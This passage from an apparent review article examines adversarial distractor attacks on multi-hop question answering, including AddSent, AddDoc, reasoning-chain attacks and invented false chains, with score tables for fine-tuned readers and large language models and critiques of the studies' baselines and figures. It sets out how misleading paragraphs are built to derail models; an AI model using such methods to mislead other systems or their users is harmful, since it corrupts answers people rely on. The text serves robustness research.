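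As a substitute for a control, Bhuiya and colleagues note that their combined and upper-bound scores are close to human results on HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues did report similar numbers, with 83.60 exact match for people and an upper bound of 96.80. But for the first figure, they compared the question writer's answer with answers from at least three other workers and kept the best match. An exact match is also harder to achieve than a correct choice from four or five options. Similar percentages on such different tests cannot show that the invented text had no effect.

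### Playoff games and home games

A question can have two defensible answers even when a reader sees no contradiction in the text. In the hockey example, the gold paragraph places the Maineiacs' home games at the Colisée, and the invented paragraph places their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. Hockey teams usually take turns hosting during a playoff series, so some playoff games are also home games. The real Maineiacs played 17 playoff games on their way to the 2007 league championship.

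If the Maple Leaf Arena was neutral or belonged to an opponent, the false chain fails as intended. If the Maineiacs moved there for the playoffs, they had two home arenas, and the question has two answers. The gold paragraph may instead mean that they played every home game at the Colisée, and then it probably conflicts with the invented paragraph. The sentence that Bhuiya and colleagues print from the invented paragraph fits all three readings.

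Most careful readers would still choose 3,677, because only the Colisée paragraph mentions home games. That makes 3,677 the better-supported answer, but it does not prove 4,500 false. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which presents a set of test questions about Arctic science, requires specific evidence in the source to contradict each wrong option under the conditions in the question. An option's absence from the source is not enough. By that stricter rule, 4,500 would be acceptable as a wrong option only if the gold paragraph covers all the home games.

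Changing a name usually gives a clearer difference than changing an ordinary word. A game by Atari Corporation does not fit a question about a game by Bally Midway, unless the two companies made it together. Comparing the two kinds of item therefore gives a stronger reply to the ambiguity objection than the user study does. If ambiguous items like the playoff one caused most of the models' errors, the attack should do more damage when it replaces ordinary words than when it replaces names. Bhuiya and colleagues found a significant difference for only one model, Llama-2-13B, which did worse on the name items. They tested GPT-4 only on name items, and its score still fell. Ambiguous modifiers may add to the measured effect, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

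### What a better human baseline would need

A better study would split readers into two groups, so that nobody sees the same question twice. One group would answer the questions with the ordinary distractors, and the other with a false chain in place of two of those distractors. Researchers would need about 200 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct at the usual 5% significance level. The 245 answers from five people are less informative than 245 independent answers, because one careless participant affects 49 of them. Recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer questions would be better.

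The readers should also have the same ten paragraphs as the models and write their own answers, so that EM and F1 mean the same thing for both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for details that would also be useful here, including how the researchers recruited people and how the human test differed from the model's. It also requires researchers to justify a human summary score that is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model.

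The wording of the validity question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that, for attacks meant to preserve a text's meaning, people shouldn't be asked whether two sentences are "similar", since they may say yes even when a few different words change the meaning. For false chains, researchers should ask whether the false answer also satisfies the question, because a reader of the hockey item could see no contradiction and still think both arenas qualify.

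Asking annotators for reasons would help distinguish a careless answer from an ambiguous question. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024), four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another in 500 cases and explained each decision. They later judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who had misread a statement could then reject their own explanation. If several annotators accepted explanations for different answers, the case was probably ambiguous.

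*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these judgments in a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each case from lasting differences between annotators. Similar data on false chains could show whether the attack makes a question harder for readers in general or mainly misleads less careful ones.

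## Experiments on models trained for the task

Researchers first attacked HotpotQA questions to test fine-tuned readers, which are models trained on the same question-answering dataset that supplies the test questions. These experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and large language models have since replaced such readers. False text misled the readers most when it shared one hop with the question and changed the other. Training on such text restored much of the lost score, but it may not have taught the models to chain facts.

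### AddSent and AddDoc

The later attacks build on AddSent, an added-sentence attack that Jia and Liang designed for questions about a single paragraph. Their program replaces the question's nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses are close together. About 50 rules then turn the altered question into a statement. These rules use a constituency parse, which groups words into phrases, rather than a dependency parse.

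Jiang and Bansal designed AddDoc to expose a shortcut specific to multi-hop questions, in which a model answers the last hop without making the first. They found this shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. In the question about the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services, for example, no distractor paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can search for that word and ignore the singer who once worked there. AddDoc removes the shortcut because the altered copy also mentions a headquarters.

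When an answer has more than one word, the program changes only one of them, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". The program replaces the company's name with a random title from the dataset, "Valencia Street Circuit". It also adds another paragraph that mentions this title, so that a model cannot learn to recognise the altered copies by titles that occur nowhere else.

The main test replaced ordinary distractors with four altered copies of each gold paragraph containing the answer. A model that has worked out which company the question is about can disregard all the copies.

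Jiang and Bansal tested the original HotpotQA model, which makes one pass over the question and context, and a two-hop model of their own. At each hop, the two-hop model's control unit identifies the most important words in the question. They also trained this model to locate the bridge entity after the first hop. They trained a second version of each model to mark the sentences that contain the evidence. The table shows EM for all four models.

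| Model | Original questions | AddDoc | Original, after adversarial training | AddDoc, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop, marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The one-hop model lost 15.65 points. The attack left comparison questions, which make up 21% of the set, unchanged, so the average loss on the other questions was closer to 20 points. When the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from an altered copy in 96.3% of cases. These models were clearly using the shortcut on many questions.

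The two-hop model kept a higher score than the one-hop model, but the second hop may not account for all of the difference. The one-hop model scored almost as high under attack after learning to mark the evidence. The two-hop model's score under attack fell to 31.80 when Jiang and Bansal left out the training on bridge entities, and to 32.46 when they removed the control unit. Training on bridge entities, the intermediate step, therefore mattered at least as much as the control unit.

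For adversarial training, Jiang and Bansal added attacked examples to the training set. Their best model then scored nearly as well under attack as on the original questions. However, using eight altered copies instead of four still lowered the scores of all four models by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

AddDoc's copies have no link to the first hop of the question. This may be why Bhuiya and colleagues later found that the copies did not lower the scores of large language models.

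### An attack on a single hop

An attack that leaves one hop intact can keep more of the connection to the question. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, developed such a method, and a revised version in Chinese followed in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Augmentation Training* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023). One of their examples asks in what year the singer of the song "Orange" was born. The singer is the comedian David O'Doherty, and the answer is 1975. The method works as follows:

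1. A classifier based on BERT selects the paragraphs most relevant to the question.
2. Other programs recognise the names in these paragraphs and extract relations between them, such as "Orange" being sung by O'Doherty. The names and relations form an entity graph.
3. The shortest path through the graph from a name in the question to the answer becomes the reasoning chain, in this case from "Orange" to O'Doherty to 1975.
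4. A neural network predicts which words of the question express the first hop.
5. The program changes a relation word in one hop, so "singer" becomes "producer".
6. It chooses a false answer and writes a statement, such as that the producer of "Orange" was born in 1950. It inserts this sentence at a random position in every paragraph.

If the question contains several names, the program starts from the one whose shortest path to the answer is longest, since that path probably covers the most reasoning. It reduces chains of more than two hops to two by merging the later hops into the second.

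The network in step 4 reads the question together with the chain. For each word, it estimates the probability *s* that the first hop starts there and the probability *e* that it ends there. It then selects the start word *i* and end word *j* that maximise

*s*(*i*) × *e*(*j*), with *i* no later than *j*.

In the example, the network should select "the singer of the song Orange". Ding and colleagues trained it on 700 questions they labelled by hand. Its F1 for these spans was only 72%, so the program must sometimes alter the wrong part of a question.

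Relation words can be common nouns, adjectives or main verbs. The program replaces them with antonyms or nearby GloVe words and leaves names and numbers unchanged. It forms the statement with rules adapted from AddSent, which again rely on a constituency parse. Ding and colleagues thus choose words using extracted relations and the predicted span, not dependency labels.

The method distinguishes four types of question. The scores are from the 2023 version and are the exact-match (EM) scores of DFGN, one of the three models tested, before and under attack.

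| Type | Share of questions | Example | Before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 49.6% | In what year was the singer of "Orange" born? | 54.1 | 14.6 |
| Intersection | 32.0% | In which state are both Rex Gene Foods and Foodtown? | 50.2 | 22.6 |
| Comparison | 12.9% | Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf? | 56.3 | 41.1 |
| Yes/no | 5.5% | Do Thomas H. Ince and Joseph McGrath have the same nationality? | 74.4 | 69.1 |

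An intersection question sets two conditions that the answer must meet independently. HotpotQA labels both bridging and intersection questions as bridge questions. The last two types have no chain to corrupt, so the program inserts a false comparison on some other point. For Ince and McGrath, it adds the claim that they have the same occupation, which is irrelevant to their nationality.

Ding and colleagues checked 100 random examples and judged that the inserted sentences were fluent and did not confuse people, but they report no human scores. Their own examples raise some doubt about that judgment. If O'Doherty produced "Orange" himself, the inserted sentence gives him a second year of birth. When the program alters the second hop instead, the inserted sentence states that the singer of "Orange" was named in 1950, which is hard to reconcile with a birth in 1975.

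### Results for three models

Ding and colleagues attacked the original HotpotQA model and two newer models that use graphs, DFGN and SAE. In the 2021 version, exact match (EM) fell from 42.5 to 29.9 for the HotpotQA model, from 55.9 to 25.6 for DFGN and from 67.7 to 43.0 for SAE.

The design of DFGN may help explain why it did worst. *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that builds a graph of the names in the text and passes information along its links, one hop at a time. The graph links any two names in the same sentence without recording how they are related. If the program that recognises names also picks out years, the inserted sentence links "Orange" directly to 1950, while the correct sentences link it to 1975 through O'Doherty. The graph does not preserve the difference between "singer" and "producer", although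 DFGN also processes the text itself, where that difference is still available.

*Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SAE, a model that first ranks the paragraphs and discards those that seem irrelevant. This filtering does not protect against the attack, because every paragraph contains the false sentence. SAE then builds a graph of sentences to identify the evidence. A separate part of the model produces the answer directly from BERT's encoding of the text.

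Ding and colleagues suggest that their attack is especially hard for graph models, which lost more points than the HotpotQA model. This fits DFGN, which lost 54% of its original score. But SAE lost 36%, not much more than the HotpotQA model's 30%, and still had the best score under attack.

They also point out that the models found the right answer more often than the right evidence. In the 2023 version, DFGN under attack scored 23.6 EM for answers but only 6.2 for evidence. Ding and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the models reason in several steps, but the evidence score is a poor guide. A model gets credit only if it selects exactly the labelled sentences, so one that selects all of them plus an inserted sentence gets none. DFGN selected an inserted sentence in 93.7% of the questions it answered wrongly, and the score doesn't show whether it also found the true evidence.

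When the attack changed DFGN's answer from correct to incorrect, the new answer was the inserted false answer 59.1% of the time. In the other cases, the attack disrupted the model without leading it to the intended answer.

### Why changing less misleads more

To find out which hop was more vulnerable, Ding and colleagues altered the first hop, the second or both. These are the EM scores on bridging questions, where a lower score means a more damaging attack:

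| Part altered | HotpotQA model | DFGN | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 26.7 | 16.4 | 47.7 |
| Second hop | 27.1 | 17.1 | 48.0 |
| Both hops | 35.4 | 28.5 | 52.9 |

Altering both hops did less damage to every model than altering only one. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the false sentence having little in common with the question when both hops change, which makes it easier to ignore. When only one hop changes, the sentence still shares the other with the question, so a model that matches words has more to match.

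Jia and Liang had found a similar pattern in single-paragraph questions. One of their main models answered correctly under AddSent more often when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases it still got right and 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word makes the false sentence much less like a short question, but leaves it sharing many words with a long one.

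Meaningless text can also mislead a model if it shares words with the question. In an attack called AddAny, a program searched for the ten-word sequence that lowered F1 the most, choosing from common English words and the words of the question. The sequences were gibberish, but they cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program was limited to common words, F1 fell only to 46.1.

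Words shared with the question cannot fully explain how strong an attack is. AddSent alters names and other words throughout the question, so its sentences should resemble the question even less than those with both hops altered. Yet DFGN scored 20.1 under AddSent on bridging and intersection questions combined, compared with about 30 when Ding and colleagues altered both hops. AddSent also differs in where it places the sentence and how it chooses the false answer, and either difference could explain the lower score.

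The difference between attacking the first hop and attacking the second is much less certain. Ding and colleagues argue that an early error leads a model further from the answer, but DFGN's scores differ by only 0.7 points, or about 26 of roughly 3,670 questions. The 2023 version also gives two scores for the first-hop attack on DFGN, 16.4 in this comparison and 14.6 in the breakdown by question type. The lower score probably comes from a new run, because DFGN's overall scores changed between the two versions. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the difference between hops. Errors in predicting the span would also blur the distinction, because some "first-hop" attacks must then alter words from the second hop.

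The attack was only slightly weaker when Ding and colleagues altered names instead of relation words. EM under attack rose from 29.9 to 30.9 for the HotpotQA model and from 43.0 to 45.1 for SAE.

Bhuiya and colleagues' later experiment fits the view that fine-tuned models match words. They trained Longformer, a model designed for long texts, on HotpotQA and gave it their invented paragraphs. Its F1 fell by 19.9 points with the usual paragraphs and by 23.7 points when all the paragraphs imitated the second sub-question. The latter set contains more text resembling the answer sentence, but no complete false chain.

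### The uncertain lead over AddSent

Ding and colleagues' 2021 figures do not establish their claim that their attack is stronger than AddSent. On bridging and intersection questions, DFGN scored 19.2 EM under their attack and 20.1 under AddSent. This gap is small, and the comparison also contains an error. It gives DFGN's score on these questions before the attack as 65.3. Because they make up about 82% of the set, an overall score of 55.9 would require DFGN to have scored about 14 on comparison and yes/no questions, which are its easiest.

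The 2021 paper's main results by question type imply scores of about 53.8 before the attack and 20.4 under it. If 20.4 is correct, AddSent was slightly more damaging. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

The 2023 version omits the figure of 65.3 and gives 17.7 for the new attack, a clearer lead. But AddSent's score is still 20.1, although DFGN's other scores have changed, so the two numbers may come from different runs of the model. According to Bhuiya and colleagues, Ding and colleagues released neither code nor data, which makes it difficult for others to check this.

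### Gains and costs of retraining

Ding and colleagues then created attacked versions of 20% of the training questions, added them to the original training set and trained each model again from scratch. These are the EM scores from 2023:

| Model | Original questions | Under attack | Original, after retraining | Under attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA model | 42.5 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 41.9 |
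| DFGN | 54.2 | 23.6 | 54.9 | 40.1 |
| SAE | 68.1 | 43.0 | 65.9 | 53.0 |

After retraining, the models scored 12.0, 16.5 and 10.0 points higher on attacked questions. The paper's text gives the first two gains as 13.3 and 31.3, but those figures compare the attacked score before retraining with the score on original questions afterwards. On the original questions, SAE lost only 2.2 points, and the other two models gained 0.7 each.

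The retrained models may have learned something other than how to chain facts. Misleading text should not make a question easier, but when Ding and colleagues trained the HotpotQA model only on attacked examples, it scored 49.0 under attack, compared with 42.5 on the original questions after ordinary training.

A likely explanation is that the false sentences reveal information about the answer. For yes/no questions, the false answer is always the opposite of the true one, and for comparison questions, it is the other of the two names. In both cases, a model can learn to reject the answer in the inserted sentence, which leaves only the right one. On other questions, the false answer often resembles the true one, such as 1999 for 1998, and so hints at what to look for.

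Jia and Liang had already seen a model adapt to the details of an attack. After they retrained one of their models on AddSent, its F1 under that attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the false sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the false answers used in training.

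*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) found that a model trained on AddSent did poorly when the false sentence was not at the end of the passage. Training on more diverse attacks made the model more robust across all the paper's tests. Ding and colleagues insert their sentences at random positions, so their retrained models could not learn to skip the last sentence.

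They also tested their retrained DFGN on the older attacks. EM rose from 20.1 to 35.3 under AddSent, but only from 38.9 to 43.0 under AddDoc. They conclude that retraining provides broad protection. However, the larger gain was under AddSent, which, like their own attack, inserts a sentence modelled on the question. AddDoc also left less room for improvement because it had lowered EM less.

A high score after retraining is weak evidence that a model chains facts. The single-paragraph model that Min and colleagues retrained also recovered, although it cannot chain facts across paragraphs. However, retraining lowered its F1 with the original distractors by about eight points, to 59.12.

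## Experiments on large language models

Bhuiya and colleagues tested whether large language models were as vulnerable to misleading text as fine-tuned reading-comprehension models. AddDoc did not lower the large language models' scores, but the parse-based distractors lowered the score of every one tested, including GPT-4. Work from 2026 suggests that newer models choose the correct reasoning chain far more often, at least when the text is short.

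### AddDoc on large models

Bhuiya and colleagues ran the first 2,000 AddDoc questions on three models that anyone can download. Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B come from Meta and have 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mixtral-8x7B comes from the French company Mistral. These are their F1 scores:

| Model | Original questions | AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |
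| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The same attack had lowered the exact-match (EM) score of the one-hop reader that Jiang and Bansal tested by almost 16 points. The large models do not seem to rely on the simple word matching that AddDoc exploits.

A language model could withstand AddDoc without chaining facts, because it could ignore the attack's unlinked copies and still use some other shortcut. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that an attack of this kind can reveal a weakness, but a model may withstand it only because the attack was badly chosen.

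### Scores with false chains

For their own attack, Bhuiya and colleagues gave each model worked examples and told it to answer only from the context, split the question into sub-questions, answer those in turn, and then give a final answer of at most five words. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a trial without false chains, Llama-2-13B scored 50.8 F1 when it answered directly but 47.9 when it reasoned first, because its answers then tended to be too long.

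The table averages the results over all versions of the attack and includes the fine-tuned Longformer for comparison.

| Model | EM before | EM under attack | F1 before | F1 under attack | Relative fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 30.9 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 33.8 | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.1 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.4 | 34.8 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.4 | 39.9 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 32% |
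| Longformer | 71.5 | 51.9 | 82.1 | 62.2 | 24% |

Of the four large language models, GPT-3.5 scored highest on ordinary questions, but the attack lowered its score the most, both in points and relative to its original score.

GPT-4 was less affected. To save money, Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 items, all with linked false paragraphs and all made by replacing a name. Its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two invented paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. If they divided the items evenly, each figure is based on about 125 questions, and the difference between a loss of 7 points and a loss of 14 could be chance. Any loss is still notable because GPT-4 had written the misleading paragraphs itself.

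### Two or four invented paragraphs

Bhuiya and colleagues varied the attack to find out which of its features lowered the models' scores. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost.

| Version of the attack | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented paragraphs | 11.1 | 12.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 |
| Four invented paragraphs | 14.7 | 21.4 | 25.3 | 35.4 |
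| Linked paragraphs | 15.2 | 15.6 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Unlinked paragraphs | 7.0 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| Second sub-question only | 7.7 | 10.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

The paper's headline figure, a relative fall of up to 45%, is for the most vulnerable model in this table, GPT-3.5, under the harshest version of the attack. With four invented paragraphs, its score dropped from 78.5 to 43.1. With two, it fell by 27%. The overall averages imply that roughly three in four items had two invented paragraphs.

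Every model's performance dropped more with four paragraphs than with two. This would happen if each extra false chain gave a model another chance to be misled, or if a model ignored the chains and guessed among the answers of the right type, since there would be more of them to choose from.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the two versions used different questions. Before the attack, Llama-2-13B scored 47.6 on the questions that later received two invented paragraphs and 40.9 on those that received four. Llama-2-70B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 66.1 and 72.7, so neither set was harder for both models. A question probably needs several replaceable words to yield four paragraphs, which would favour long questions with many conditions. The same problem affects the other comparisons in the table, and attacking every question in every version would have avoided it.

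### Linked and unlinked paragraphs

In the linked version of the hockey example, both invented paragraphs are about the Maple Leaf Arena. To break the link, Bhuiya and colleagues combined paragraphs from different altered questions. The playoff paragraph might then appear beside one giving the capacity of another invented arena that nothing connects to the team. The context would still contain misleading text about both hops, but no complete false chain. If models are misled because they follow false chains, the unlinked version should mislead them less.

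Unlinked paragraphs, which do not form a complete chain, did less harm than linked ones to the Llama-2 models and Mixtral, but not to GPT-3.5, which lost 25.2 points with unlinked paragraphs and 23.8 with linked ones. GPT-3.5's score before the attack was also higher on the unlinked set, so its relative fall was about 32% in both cases.

Results on the version built from the second sub-question are evidence against the possibility that GPT-3.5 only looked for text that matched the last hop, such as any sentence about how many people an arena seats. In that version, every invented paragraph gives a false answer to the last hop and none is about the first. GPT-3.5 lost only 16.1 points, although it had more false capacities to choose from.

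The invented paragraph about the first hop therefore seems to harm GPT-3.5 even when no other paragraph continues from it to an answer. The model may accept the Maple Leaf Arena as the bridge entity, find no capacity for it, and guess or reply that the text does not contain the answer. Either response would usually score zero, even though the model would have tried to chain the facts. Bhuiya and colleagues report scores but not the wrong answers, so their results cannot confirm this.

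Llama-2-13B fits the false-chain explanation best. It lost 7.0 points with unlinked paragraphs and 7.7 with text about the second sub-question alone, but 15.2 with a complete chain. For Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, linking the paragraphs increased the loss by only about three or four points, which the difference in questions could explain.

Bhuiya and colleagues compare the version whose false text covers only the second sub-question with the average of all the others. All four large language models did better on that version, and they take this as further evidence that false chains are what make the items hard. But the average mixes linked and unlinked paragraphs, so the difference could come from having any false text about the first hop, whether or not it is part of a chain.

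The version limited to the second sub-question is also the most similar to AddDoc, yet it lowered these models' scores by 8 to 16 points. Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to the small details that their method changes. They may be right, but the two tests used different questions, and AddDoc's include comparison questions that the attack leaves unchanged.

### Names and ordinary words

The paper reports a significant difference between replacing names and replacing other words only for Llama-2-13B, which did worse when names were replaced. However, the two column labels in the results are probably swapped.

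The overall averages are consistent with only about 15% of the items being in the column for names, although the program replaced a name in about four in five items. A separate test of prompting methods used only ordinary-word items with two invented paragraphs. Llama-2-13B scored 39.8 before the attack and 20.4 under it in that test. In the main results, it scored 41.7 and 22.2 in the column for names, and 46.6 and 35.8 in the column for other words.

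If the labels are reversed, Llama-2-13B lost about twice as many points on ordinary words as on names. Ordinary words are more likely to leave a question ambiguous, so ambiguity may explain part of this model's drop. It is a poor explanation for the other three models, because their relative drops were nearly the same for both kinds of item: 29% and 30% for Mixtral, 21% on both for Llama-2-70B, and 32% on both for GPT-3.5.

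### Prompts that might help

Bhuiya and colleagues tried two ways of making the Llama-2 models more careful. One was self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. The other added an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. These are the F1 scores:

| Prompt | Llama-2-13B before | Llama-2-13B under attack | Llama-2-70B before | Llama-2-70B under attack |
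|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 39.8 | 20.4 | 49.4 | 34.4 |
| With self-consistency | 40.1 | 23.9 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
| With added instruction | 38.8 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 29.8 |

Self-consistency raised the scores under attack by 3.5 and 1.6 points. The paper's text gives a gain of 4.2 points, which does not follow from these numbers. The added instruction raised the smaller model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the larger model's by 4.6. At most 119 questions qualified for this test, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

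If the models made the same mistake repeatedly, one would expect a small gain from self-consistency. Voting removes occasional errors, but if a model follows the false chain on most of its attempts, the majority vote selects the false answer.

### False chains that branch at every hop

Bhuiya and colleagues used two-hop questions, and the models could have known many of the answers from training. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) addressed both limits. It started from MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset of two- to four-hop questions, each already split into sub-questions.

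One of these questions is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A language model rewrote the supporting paragraphs, replacing every intermediate and final answer with an invented one, while the question stayed the same. A model that answers from memory with the real founder now gets the question wrong.

The language model then invented false chains, one for each hop. Each follows the correct chain up to a certain hop and departs from it there by changing the relation and the answer. For the *UHF* question, the result might look like this, with names made up for illustration:

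| Chain | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Larkfield Pictures distributed *UHF* | Anna Rohde founded Larkfield Pictures |
| Departs at the first hop | Brennick Films advertised *UHF* | Tom Weller founded Brennick Films |
| Departs at the second hop | Larkfield Pictures distributed *UHF* | Sara Lind managed Larkfield Pictures |

Each false answer has the same type as the answer it replaces, so a person's name is always replaced with another person's name. To reject Weller, a model has to distinguish distributing from advertising, while rejecting Lind requires finding the right company and then distinguishing founding from managing.

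Yun and colleagues measured how much each change lowered the models' performance. The table shows EM for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, and for a small open model.

| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Rewritten with invented facts | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
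| No context | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The false chains probably lowered Gemini's score by 6.59 points, less than the 8.22 points it lost when the facts became counterfactual. This drop is based on the paper's main results, which list Gemini's score in the full setting as 44.27. The paper also gives that score as 47.74, which would make the drop only 3.12 points. The higher score is less likely to be right because Gemini scored 44.89 on two-hop questions, 45.13 on three-hop and 40.74 on four-hop, and an average cannot be higher than all of its parts.

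Yun and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. Part of the loss may instead occur because memory no longer helps, and part may come from errors in the rewritten text, which they do not describe having people check.

Longer questions were harder. GPT-4o fell from 43.84 EM with two hops to 31.85 with four, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 43.52 to 31.11. This does not isolate the difficulty of chaining more facts, because a question with *N* hops also comes with *N* false chains. The chain that departs at the first hop needs *N* new paragraphs, the next needs *N* − 1, and so on, so the number of false paragraphs can reach

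*N* + (*N* − 1) + ... + 1 = *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

A two-hop question gets three false paragraphs and a four-hop question gets ten. A fair test of the effect of length would keep this number constant.

### Noise that nobody built as a chain

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger losses, of up to 80%. The researchers collected eleven datasets, with 2,766 examples in all, covering document-based questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They tested seven models under four conditions: no added text, random documents, unrelated chat histories, and hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the question but do not help answer it.

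The 80% loss is atypical. It comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues average the scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. On one customer-service test, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean of the same eleven scores, its loss would be about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% by the harmonic mean.

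MuSiQue is one of the eleven datasets, and its results are the most relevant to multi-hop questions:

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
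| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

The scores are also more generous than EM. For most datasets, Lee and colleagues sampled several answers and gave credit if at least one of *k* was right, with *k* = 8 where a dataset did not set its own value. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, a question earns

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Under this rule, a model can be misled on most of its attempts and still get nearly full credit.

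Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of 50 points is hard to reconcile with the few points it lost to the false chains in CRiT-QA. The hard negatives for MuSiQue were the dataset's own distractors, which were not designed to form a chain that fails one condition, so they should be easier to reject. Some of the loss probably comes from differences in contexts, prompts and scoring between the two studies. At most, the results show that similar-looking text can be very disruptive without forming a false chain.

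Lee and colleagues also grouped their examples by how closely the added text resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. The paper reports that accuracy declined as the reasoning grew longer.

Lee and colleagues got mixed results from training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One version added a reward for quoting the useful part of the context. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 8.1 to 34.3 with rewards for correct answers alone and to 30.3 with the extra reward. Qwen3-4B rose less, from 17.5 to 22.4 and 20.5 respectively. The extra reward helped more on average across all eleven datasets than on MuSiQue. These scores may not be comparable with those in the earlier table, because Qwen3-30B-A3B starts at 46.5 in the training results but scores 22.2 in the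 main results.

### Models released in 2026

The models in these studies are now old. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) included models released in 2026 and deliberately gave them rival chains. They also re-tested 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' items, on which three of these models averaged 87.8% correct with the false chains present.

They made their own, harder items by rewriting MuSiQue questions with invented names in both the question and the text, then adding rival chains that replace one relation in the correct chain with a similar one. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote another displayed at West Museum. Harbor Museum is the only correct answer to a question about where the son's manuscript is displayed, but a model that only looks for a museum would find two candidates.

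Tao and colleagues used 73 questions to separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the rivals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Models | Original questions | Rewritten, no rivals | Rewritten, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models | 65.5 | 58.8 | 19.5 |
| Three models from 2026 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 82.8 |

The score of GPT-4o, one of the earlier models, fell from 68.5 to 16.4 when the rivals were added. The score of Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 2026, fell from 94.5 to 89.0. The newer models are still vulnerable, but the rivals lowered their scores by about 10 points on average, compared with 39 for the earlier group.

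The rewriting did little harm to the newer models, unlike the invented facts in CRiT-QA. A likely reason is that Tao and colleagues also changed the names in the question. A model may have memorised who distributed *UHF*, but it has memorised nothing about Evan Hale. This supports Yun and colleagues' view that much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss came from conflict with memorised facts, not merely from being unable to rely on them, although the two studies tested different models.

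Rival chains that broke exactly one relation and kept the rest intact lowered the earlier models' scores to 25.3%, compared with 34.2% for looser rivals. Ding and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in fine-tuned reader models.

Models still have difficulty with long texts. Tao and colleagues hid similar chains in documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and asked sixteen models 216 questions, three times each. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and Kimi K3 54.5%. Only one other model passed 50%, and the lowest score was 26.1%. These scores reflect both the difficulty of finding the facts and the difficulty of choosing between chains. How much each contributed is unknown, because Tao and colleagues compared results with and without rival chains only on the shorter questions.

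### Choosing the wrong chain or failing to chain

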